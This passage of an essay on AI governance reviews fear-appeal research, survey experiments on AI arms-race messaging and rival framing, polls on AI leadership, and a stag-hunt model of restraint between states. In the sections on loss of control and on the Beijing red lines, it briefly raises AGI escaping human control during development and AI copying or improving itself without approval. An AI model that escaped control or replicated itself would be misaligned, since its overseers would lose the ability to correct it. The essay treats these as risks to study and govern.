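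Everyone then read two invented news stories. In the first, Ukrainian missiles hit targets deep inside Russia. In the second, Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and killed at least 15,000 people. Participants rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Not shown the graphics | Shown the graphics |
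|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Democrats | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |
| All Britons | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| Conservatives | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) |

Support fell by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and 2.9 in Britain. Ingram describes all the results as statistically significant at the usual 95% level, but neither country's drop reaches that level on a standard test. Differences at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time in the United States and 15% in Britain. With the two countries combined, the figure is about 2%, so the information probably reduced support a little.

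Ingram gives more prominence to the fall of about a third among voters for the governing parties, the Democrats and the Conservatives. Democratic voters account for the whole effect in the United States. Among all other Americans, the number who favoured a nuclear strike rose slightly, from 62 to 65. Democrats may have been more willing to believe the science, or to apply it to a decision by a president they supported. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and results for subgroups are often unreliable.

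The survey measured opinions immediately after people saw the graphics, so we don't know how long the effect lasted. The question also warned all respondents that the stronger responses risked a wider nuclear war, which may explain why four in five opposed a nuclear strike or had no preference even without the graphics. Ingram asked about retaliation in a crisis, not about building or cutting arsenals. Survey experiments on AI have since tested the choice between racing and restraint more directly.

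### Why loss of control is harder to establish

Nobody can test nuclear winter without a nuclear war, but scientists could break the claim into physical steps and check some of them against observations of volcanoes and forest fires. Soviet and American scientists used much the same equations. They disagreed about measurable quantities, such as the amount of smoke from a burning city, and new data could in principle narrow those disagreements.

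There is no comparable model for loss of control of AGI. Researchers can study how current systems misbehave, but they disagree about how far the results apply to systems much more capable than people. A government could not expect better engineering to protect its country's crops from the smoke of its own nuclear attack, but it may believe that its engineers would keep control of AGI where a rival's would fail.

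Loss of control would bear more directly on an arms race than nuclear winter did. A government that believed in nuclear winter could keep building missiles as long as it never fired them in large numbers. If AGI could escape control during development or testing, merely building it would be dangerous.

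## What research on fear appeals finds

Carl Sagan thought that people frightened of nuclear war might stop thinking about it if they saw nothing they could do. Psychologists have tested similar ideas since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. They call these warnings fear appeals, meaning messages that describe a serious threat to get people to change their behaviour. Presenting AGI as a shared threat is also a fear appeal, but one meant to change how governments behave.

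### Controlling the danger or the fear

In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal suggested that frightened people may try to control either the danger or their own fear, but he did not explain when they would do one or the other. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain this.

In this model, hearers first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they ignore the rest of the message. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not think the gas was very dangerous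 or that their own homes had much of it.

If the threat seems serious, hearers become afraid and then consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message does not tell them, they rely on experience and existing beliefs.

People who think they can deal with a threat try to control the danger. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen, for example, will take some to the beach. Those who think they can't may try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding thinking about it, or deciding that the speaker is trying to manipulate them. The perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines which kind of reaction it is.

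Witte's "critical point" is where perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy. If people have moderate confidence in the remedy, a more frightening message should work better up to that point and then suddenly work worse. If they have almost no confidence in it, any serious threat should lead them to reject the message.

Witte classed fallout from nuclear weapons and accidents at nuclear reactors as dangers that people dread but feel unable to prevent. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know how to prevent accidents and what radiation would do to them.

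### Does fear backfire without a remedy?

A typical experiment compares people who receive a frightening message with people who receive a milder one or none. Researchers often express the difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.29 means that a random person who received the frightening message has about a 58% chance of following the advice more closely than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

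Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of more than 100 articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). The French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), reports that stronger fear appeals correlated with attitudes at 0.14, intentions at 0.11 and behaviour at 0.15 (equivalent to *d* between 0.2 and 0.3). They also correlated with defensive reactions, such as denial and avoidance, at 0.20. A frightening message can therefore persuade some people while making others defensive.

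Strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness, as Witte's model predicts. The model also implies that fear should persuade people much more when efficacy is high, but Allen and Witte found no significant sign of this. Threat and efficacy each seemed to increase persuasion separately, though Allen and Witte did not regard the test as conclusive.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) challenged the idea that fear backfires when efficacy is low. It combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.29. Messages with a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of messages without one, but both kinds persuaded people. The paper also tested many other conditions and found none in which fear appeals backfired on average.

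This finding is weaker evidence against Witte's model than it seems, because people who hear a message that leaves out the remedy may already know of one. Most people already believe that vaccines work, so a warning about a disease doesn't need to say so. Few people are likely to be as confident that a treaty on AGI would work.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) came closer to testing the hopeless case. It separated messages that did not discuss whether the remedy worked from messages that cast doubt on it, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. In 17 comparisons involving messages that cast doubt, the average *d* was still 0.23. This is hard to reconcile with a general backfire effect, although 17 comparisons are not many and the outcomes did not include denial or anger.

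| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average *d* | *d* with efficacy information | *d* without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Bigsby and Albarracín's efficacy figures are for statements that the remedy works. They found no extra benefit from telling people they could carry it out, but only one experiment had varied that assurance separately. By contrast, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, gives special weight to people's confidence in their own ability and argues against threatening messages.

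In a few individual experiments, fear does make a message less persuasive. In the data that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, a frightening message about HIV had an effect of 0.76 when it endorsed condoms and −0.19 when it cast doubt on them. Each figure comes from only 30 people, so the negative one could easily be due to chance. A 1966 experiment by Chu used about 240 people at each of three levels of efficacy. Fear changed behaviour in the intended direction at all three, with effects of 0.36, 0.52 and 1.71. On this evidence, fear is more persuasive with a credible remedy but can still persuade people a little without one.

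Making a frightening message more frightening may not help. In 21 samples that allowed the comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in effectiveness between moderate and high levels of fear.

### Dangers that no one person can prevent

Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in about four in five of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students. Most of the research is about health, where people's own actions can make a real difference to their risk. Climate change is more like AGI because it threatens everyone and nobody can prevent it alone.

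Neither meta-analysis reports climate messages separately, but both have a category for environmental and social dangers. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a *d* of 0.24 for this category, from 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06, from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. Their analysis counted intentions and behaviour but not attitudes, so environmental warnings may affect what people think more than what they do. With so few experiments, the difference between 0.24 and 0.06 may also be due to chance.

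Low efficacy could explain why these warnings do less than warnings about cancer, but the topics also differ in other ways, such as cancer being a more personal danger. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, a stronger warning about a threat to the hearer's family had an effect of 0.84 on attitudes, while one about a threat to the nation had an effect of 0.01. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so this is only weak evidence that warnings about a danger to one's country change attitudes less.

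### Warnings about catastrophic AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics often argue. They ran three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

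The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Regardless of which headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

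This is good evidence that stories about extinction do not make the public forget present harms. A legislature has limited time, though, and could still neglect one problem while dealing with another. The experiments also suggest that denial is not the usual reaction, because people who read the frightening headlines took the danger more seriously on average. In Witte's model, however, that is only the first judgement, and Hoes and Gilardi do not report whether their readers thought anything could be done.

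*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers a much longer warning. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes at Harvard that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

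Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median looks larger than it was because people chose from broad ranges. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, 9 became more worried. None of the 10 self-described experts did, and 2 became less worried.

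The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who cope with a frightening subject by avoiding it would probably have stayed at home, so the study could not show how common avoidance is. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second.

Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short texts about AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts caused the change.

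People who fear losing control of AI are not always resigned to it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people with this fear were more likely to worry that regulation was insufficient. Support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought current policy was adequate. These are correlations, so the wish for stronger rules may have come before the fear.

A proper test of Witte's model would give everyone the same warning and vary only the remedy. Hoes and Gilardi did not run such a test, and neither did Kestin and Soares or Ingram, in his survey on nuclear winter.

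### What efficacy would mean for a government

All these studies tested individuals, so applying their results to states is an inference. People can protect themselves with sunscreen whatever their neighbours do, but a government that gives up AGI is safe from it only if its rivals give it up too. The government would believe that restraint would work only if it expected rivals to join and thought it could detect cheating. It would believe that it could carry restraint out only if it thought it could control its own companies and win enough support at home.

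Officials who believed in the danger but doubted that restraint would work might try to control their fear. They could assume that their own engineers would keep control of AGI, avoid commissioning studies of the risk, or accuse people who warn them of helping a rival. Eugene Rabinowitch thought the atomic scientists' campaign had affected the American public in a similar way.

A government can also respond to the danger by trying to build AGI first, in the hope of building it more safely, which is a response Witte's model does not cover. Officials may trust this plan more than a treaty because they can start without a rival's consent. A frightening message with no credible plan for restraint could therefore lead to a race even if nobody denies the danger.

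A remedy also has to look fair to the hearer, and the Baruch Plan did not look fair to Moscow.

### The same warning with and without an agreement

Suppose experts warn a government that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one state races to AGI and 25% if two do. The payoffs are those of the earlier stag hunt, and the government puts the chance that its rival will hold back at only 20%. The government races because its expected payoff is −22 from racing and −24 from holding back.

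Now suppose the experts give the same warning but add a plan. Both countries would declare their largest data centres, admit inspectors and limit the computing power used to train any one AI system. Either could withdraw if inspectors found a violation. If the plan persuades the government that its rival is 60% likely to hold back, restraint becomes the better choice, even though the danger has not changed.

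The experts could instead leave out the plan and make the warning more frightening, with risks of 40% and 45%. The government then holds back if it believes them, but races if it reacts with denial and decides that the risks are only 5% and 10%.

| Message and reaction | Risks the government believes | Chance it gives its rival of holding back | Expected payoff from holding back | Expected payoff from racing |
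|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 20% and 25% | 20% | −24 | −22 |
| Same warning with a checkable agreement | 20% and 25% | 60% | −12 | −16 |
| More frightening warning, believed | 40% and 45% | 20% | −40 | −42 |
| More frightening warning, denied | 5% and 10% | 20% | −12 | −7 |

Inspections could help even if they did not change the government's opinion of its rival. Suppose they revealed cheating early enough for the government to partly catch up, raising its payoff from holding back while the rival races from −30 to −27. The government would then need to put the chance that the rival would hold back at only 17%, instead of one in three, so its original estimate of 20% would be enough.

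The 60% figure is arbitrary, and real inspections might raise confidence much less. A government that suspected hidden data centres might not change its estimate at all, so a speaker can't create a sense of efficacy just by mentioning a treaty.

### Do governments respond like frightened people?

A government can refuse restraint that can't be verified without being frightened or in denial. In the example, the warning alone leads to a race because the government distrusts its rival. Only the last row of the table depends on Witte's psychological account. The meta-analyses give little support to the idea that frightening messages usually backfire.

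Interests and institutions also shape what governments do. A president may be frightened and still fail to get a treaty through the legislature, or may give up a weapon without being frightened because officials think it useless, as Nixon did with biological weapons in 1969. Ministries and companies have reasons to welcome some warnings and dismiss others. The US Air Force, for example, welcomed warnings of a missile gap. An agency that plays down the risks of AGI may likewise be protecting its budget, in which case more reassurance about a treaty would not change its position.

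But individuals make the decisions inside these institutions, and elected governments have to consider voters, to whom the experiments apply more directly. The objection also doesn't change the main practical advice, which is to attach a workable remedy to a warning. Witte would do this so that people don't turn away from the warning, and a game theorist would do it because a government needs a reason to expect restraint from its rival.

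The game and Witte's model imply different courses of action when no workable agreement is available. In the game, a more frightening warning makes restraint more attractive as long as the government believes it, but in Witte's model the extra fear may stop the government from believing it.

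## Survey experiments on rivalry, common danger and AI

A warning about AI might make people want restraint, or it might make them want their own country to win. Survey experiments can help show which. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups, then ask everyone the same questions. Because only chance decides who reads which message, a large enough difference in the answers can be attributed to the messages. An ordinary poll records what people think but not what led them to think it.

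In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report what seems to be the first experiment comparing messages about an AI race with China. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe had registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits their ability to pick out favourable results afterwards.

### Three messages about an arms race

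All 2,000 people first read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter read nothing more, and the others each read one of three further messages.

The nationalist message said that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo from a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.

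The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and that accidents might escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

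Everyone then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

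The table uses the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The average scores leave out people who answered "don't know", about one in eight.

| Message | Agree: invest more in military AI | Average score | Agree: work hard to cooperate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-race introduction only | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
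| War risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

The only clear effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This figure is not in percentage points, since the share of people who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. It seems to be the relative fall in the average score. In the table that score falls by 0.19, or about 31%, and counting each "don't know" as an average answer brings the fall to about 27%. Their own summary says that the message "slightly decreases" support, which describes the size of the effect better.

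Even this effect could be luck. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, according to a simple test on the published answers. But Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages on two questions, and the chance that at least one of the six comparisons would look that strong by luck is roughly one in ten. It is also odd that the common-humanity message, which contained the same warning, left support for military investment unchanged. Perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning, or perhaps Musk's mention of a world war caused most of the effect.

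None of the messages clearly raised support for cooperation. The war-risk message added 0.06 to the average and the common-humanity message 0.05. But with about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real rise of 0.1 or even 0.2.

The nationalist message did not raise support for military investment either. This may be because all participants had already read that an arms race with China was beginning, so even the comparison group had received part of the strategic-prize framing. The experiment could measure only the effect of further talk of a race after that first mention.

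All the messages concerned military AI and war. The war-risk text mentioned systems their owners could not control, but it presented the race as the cause of the danger. A warning that AGI would be deadly no matter who built it might have had a different effect.

### Wanting to race and to cooperate

People's support for military investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05. If most people had seen the two policies as alternatives, supporting one and opposing the other, the correlation would have been close to −1. The correlation was slightly stronger among readers of the war-risk message, at −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

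People can reasonably support both military investment and cooperation, since NATO combined new missiles with an offer of talks in 1979. But some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown in a survey, which would hide a real conflict between the two policies. Zhang and Dafoe thought future messages should explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely, and suggested trying newspaper articles or videos.

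They also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on particular problems. The public's average answer was 48% for making AI systems safe and consistent with human values, and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy. The 48% is above the one-in-three chance that justified restraint in the earlier stag hunt, but cooperating on safety is much easier than giving up a race, so people who expect the countries to cooperate on safety may not expect them to stop racing.

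### Describing the rival

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower AI development and described China as a grave danger. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objected in a letter published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He cited an unnamed study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The study is almost certainly Ghosn and Bayram's *The cost of dehumanization* (2025), which reports an experiment on Americans in late 2018.

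The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed 908 answers. Everyone read about attacks by the terrorist group Islamic State (ISIS), and then an invented news item in which America's top general and the CIA director said the country needed to cooperate with Iran to defeat ISIS in Syria. They then read about a fictional Senator Ramsey, who had once opposed working with Iran but had changed his mind after a briefing.

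Half the participants read that Ramsey had said the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. The other half read that he had said an apocalyptic cult ran Iran, and that any agreement with it was like "an agreement with the devil". Ghosn and Bayram also described him as a Republican to some participants and a Democrat to others.

When Ramsey was a Republican, the harsher language lowered average support for cooperation from 2.85 to 2.45 on a 1-to-4 scale. Ghosn and Bayram estimate that strong support fell from 20% to 9% and strong opposition rose from 7% to 16%. When Ramsey was a Democrat, the effect was about a third as large in their statistical model and could be due to chance.

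People who were more afraid of ISIS, the common enemy, were not significantly more willing to work with Iran, but people with warmer feelings towards Iran were. These are correlations, and participants reported their feelings after reading the messages, so they are weaker evidence than the effect of the senator's words. Still, they suggest that a shared threat may not be enough if people think badly of the proposed partner.

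The experiment gives Falcucci's argument only partial support. The senator's words were far more extreme than "authoritarian" or "grave danger", the terms Falcucci complained about. The senator also made claims about Iran's aims and the value of any agreement with it. Someone who believed those claims would have good reason to oppose cooperation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the insult from that of the information. In addition, the experiment involved fighting a third party together, which is a different kind of cooperation from accepting limits on one's own technology.

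In experiments about leaving the World Trade Organization, Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo found in *Angry Rhetoric* that belligerent language lowered support for international organisations whatever the substance of the argument. A speaker who believes that China is dangerous could therefore lose less support for an agreement by saying so calmly.

Who makes a proposal also affects how people judge it. Ghosn and Bayram describe a 1990 experiment in which Americans liked a disarmament plan more when they thought it came from Reagan than when they thought it came from Gorbachev. In a later experiment, Israelis and Palestinians each thought less of a peace plan when researchers attributed it to the other side. These experiments are better evidence of reactive devaluation than the Baruch Plan, because only the supposed author changed while the terms stayed the same. They give some reason to expect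 that the same safety proposal would sound worse in Beijing if it came from Washington, and vice versa.

In experiments reported in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about a Chinese threat also raised support for an assertive foreign policy among both Democrats and Republicans. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025), a psychology paper, concludes that a common threat can either help or hinder cooperation between groups, depending on how well they already get along. If this holds for states, the same warning about AGI could make allies cooperate more and rivals cooperate less.

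### Telling people that power is shifting

Strategic-prize messages often include the claim that a rival is about to take the lead. In *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024) tested a similar claim about economic power in parallel surveys of 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese people, conducted from November 2020 to February 2021.

Participants considered a trade agreement with another country. Some saw a graph forecasting that their economy would be pulling ahead of the partner's by 2030, and others saw one forecasting that the partner would be overtaking them. Some of the graphs shown to Americans named China as the rising partner, and some of those shown to Chinese participants named the United States as the declining one. A comparison group saw no forecast.

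The results supported the researchers' prediction that people in a rising power would be more willing to cooperate on trade than people in a declining one. Across the full samples, 72% of Chinese participants and 56% of American participants supported an agreement. Because the gap is between two countries rather than randomly assigned groups, factors other than the balance of power may explain it.

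Many Americans already believe that the United States is declining relative to China. In a Carnegie Endowment poll (2026), nearly two-thirds said that China matched or exceeded the United States in global power, and 47% thought that China had overtaken it or would within five years. A speaker who adds that China is about to win in AI may reinforce a belief that makes cooperation less attractive.

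But the result may not carry over from trade to AI restraint. People in a declining power may oppose trade because they think it helps the rival grow. An agreement that limited both countries' AI would slow the rival too, so a country that expected to be overtaken might welcome one. The rising country might refuse, because a freeze would keep it behind.

### Chinese citizens and American experts

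Experiments on Chinese respondents mostly concern trade or general attitudes. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports that Chinese citizens became less supportive of trade after learning of American protectionism, and that a further experiment found a similar effect on support for cooperation on technology. These respondents were reacting to American actions. If the same applies to AI, American limits on chip sales could reduce Chinese support for an agreement even if American speakers chose their words carefully.

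Friendlier contact can have the opposite effect. In China Data Lab's *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, researchers told American and Chinese participants that they had been paired with somebody taking the same survey in the other country. Both groups then viewed the other country more favourably. However, people can like another country without trusting its government to obey a treaty, and that trust is more important for AGI.

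Warnings about AGI may also reach a less concerned audience in China. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports a poll of students at leading universities in which misaligned AI ranked last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Still, 31% thought the government should regulate AI and only 6% thought it should not. These students may support controls for reasons unrelated to extinction, so a message about fraud or social stability might persuade them more.

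There appears to be no published experiment on how serving officials respond to messages about AGI. The nearest equivalent, *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023), surveyed foreign-policy staff at American think tanks as well as the public. It varied a fictional rising power's foreign aid and investment, so that the country seemed either content with the existing international order or keen to overturn it, to see how this affected judgements of its intentions. A similar experiment on AI could tell such experts that China had either opened a data centre to inspectors or refused to, and ask what they expected it to do next.

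### What the polls add

Polls show that many people now want both leadership in AI and oversight of it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) covers 2,000 Americans surveyed in March and April 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or higher.

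*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reports more results from the same survey. It found that 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10.

The survey also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans can see AI as a national contest and still trust international or shared bodies to oversee it.

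That interpretation may overstate support for international control. A public-private partnership could consist entirely of American companies and agencies, and a multinational one could include Britain and Japan but leave out China. The question was also about who should "manage and operate" the systems, not about inspecting someone else's.

The survey's correlations are more informative. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership instead of "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but had no significant relation to choosing a multinational partnership. People who worry about AI itself therefore seem more inclined to favour a multinational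 partnership than people who worry about China. Many people worry about both, and the survey cannot show what would happen if a message increased one worry but not the other.

For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Pew and RAND used different answer scales, so the 43% figure does not show that enthusiasm had fallen since RAND's survey. Including the "somewhat" answers brings Pew's total to 77%.

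Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 or over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56% against 26%). Asked which country was ahead, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, and a third were not sure. A message that the United States must not lose its lead may puzzle people who think China is already ahead.

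Surveys from other countries suggest that the two leading AI powers are unusual in not preferring international regulation of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred it to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. An earlier poll, in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), found that more American voters chose international bodies to manage AI risk than chose either governments or companies. The questions differed, so the results do not necessarily mean that Americans changed their minds.

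*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that people who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety than innovation, while people who generally favoured international cooperation were more supportive of international regulation. A frightening message about AI could therefore increase demand for safety rules without increasing demand for a treaty, particularly in a country that prefers to make its own rules.

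Groups with a stake in the results commission some of the polls. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll in which Americans cared more about guardrails and copyright than about leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes musicians, actors and writers, paid for the poll. The finding may be right, but a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to release.

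### From an answer on a screen to a treaty

Participants in the experiments by Zhang and Dafoe and by Ghosn and Bayram read a short text and answered questions soon afterwards. The effects may have faded within days. Repetition might also strengthen them, since real campaigns last for years and involve many speakers. Neither experiment followed up with participants, so it is hard to know whether fading or repetition matters more.

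Neither study showed people a counterargument to the message they had just read. In public debate, someone who hears that an AI race could end in war soon hears that China will race anyway. A fair test would include that reply, because a message that stops persuading people once they hear the obvious objection is of little use to a government seeking a treaty.

Voters also don't negotiate treaties. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and still signed the INF Treaty with it in 1987, so harsh language does not rule out a later agreement. A leader with a reputation for toughness may even find it easier to sell one, though Ghosn and Bayram's results point the other way. Ghosn and Bayram suggest that hostile images bind leaders less than the public because leaders have secret information, but leaders are not immune. They cite research in which President George H. W. Bush changed his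 mind about Gorbachev only after a long run of evidence and, finally, the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Public opinion probably affects a treaty's survival more than its terms. A government that has told its voters for years that China can't be trusted will find it harder to explain why Chinese inspectors should enter American data centres. The Chinese government does not face competitive elections, so the American results are an even weaker guide to what it would do. Agreement between public opinion and policy is also poor evidence that the public influenced the policy. RAND found that Americans shared the White House's view of AI as a race, but officials may have followed public opinion, led it, or reached the same conclusion independently.

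### Separating the danger from the rival

The war-risk message combined two claims, that the race was dangerous and that China was racing. The portrayal of Iran in Ramsey's remarks varied, but everyone read the same account of ISIS. A proper test of a message about AGI would vary the descriptions of the danger and the rival independently.

Researchers could give each participant two short paragraphs, each in one of two versions, which would make four groups. The first paragraph would either explain in neutral terms what AGI is or warn that it might escape control no matter who built it. The second would describe China either as determined to win and likely to cheat, or as worried about losing control and willing to accept inspections. Both descriptions of China could use real quotations, since Chinese officials and scientists have said different things.

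Participants would then estimate the chances of a catastrophe and of China keeping an agreement. Next, they would have to choose between a limit on both countries' AI and a faster American programme. Forcing a choice would avoid the problem in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, where people could support both policies. A parallel survey in China would describe the United States in the same two ways. A month later, after half the participants had read a counterargument, everyone would answer again.

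In the earlier stag hunt, suppose the warning raises a person's estimates of the risks from 12% and 17% to 20% and 25%. The minimum chance of Chinese restraint at which the person would favour restraint then falls from about 71% to about 33%. A person who puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 50% would switch from racing to restraint. If the hostile description has lowered that estimate to 20%, the person would still favour racing despite the warning.

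| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The warning raises support for a limit under both descriptions of China | The danger persuades people whatever they think of the rival |
| The warning works only when China seems willing to accept inspections | Fear needs some trust in the rival to produce restraint |
| The warning raises support for a faster programme when China seems hostile | The hybrid framing can push people towards a race |

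If the warning had an effect as big as the one in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the experiment would need about 1,200 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Testing whether the hostile description cancelled that effect would take about 4,700 people in each country, more than twice as many as Zhang and Dafoe surveyed.

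## The messages that nobody wins an AI race and that the leader wins it

Since 2023, governments have heard far more about an AI race than the few sentences that participants in Zhang and Dafoe's survey read. Scientists have warned them that advanced AI could destroy everybody, while politicians and executives have told them that the leading country will win. Many people on both sides believe that AI could become powerful enough to decide the balance of power, but the two sides disagree about whether the country that built it could use that power safely.

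### Warnings of a common danger

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several Chinese academics. Rendall and colleagues point out that many signatories were independent of the industry, which makes it harder to dismiss the statement as marketing.

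The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. It named no country and proposed no remedy, so an official could agree with all of it and still conclude that the United States should build the technology first.

That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that many of the risks called for international cooperation. They promised to study the risks and keep talking, but accepted no limits. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, backed plans to test new models before release.

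Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Beijing has less reason to dismiss these proposals as American because Chinese scientists helped write them, though scientists can't commit their governments to anything.

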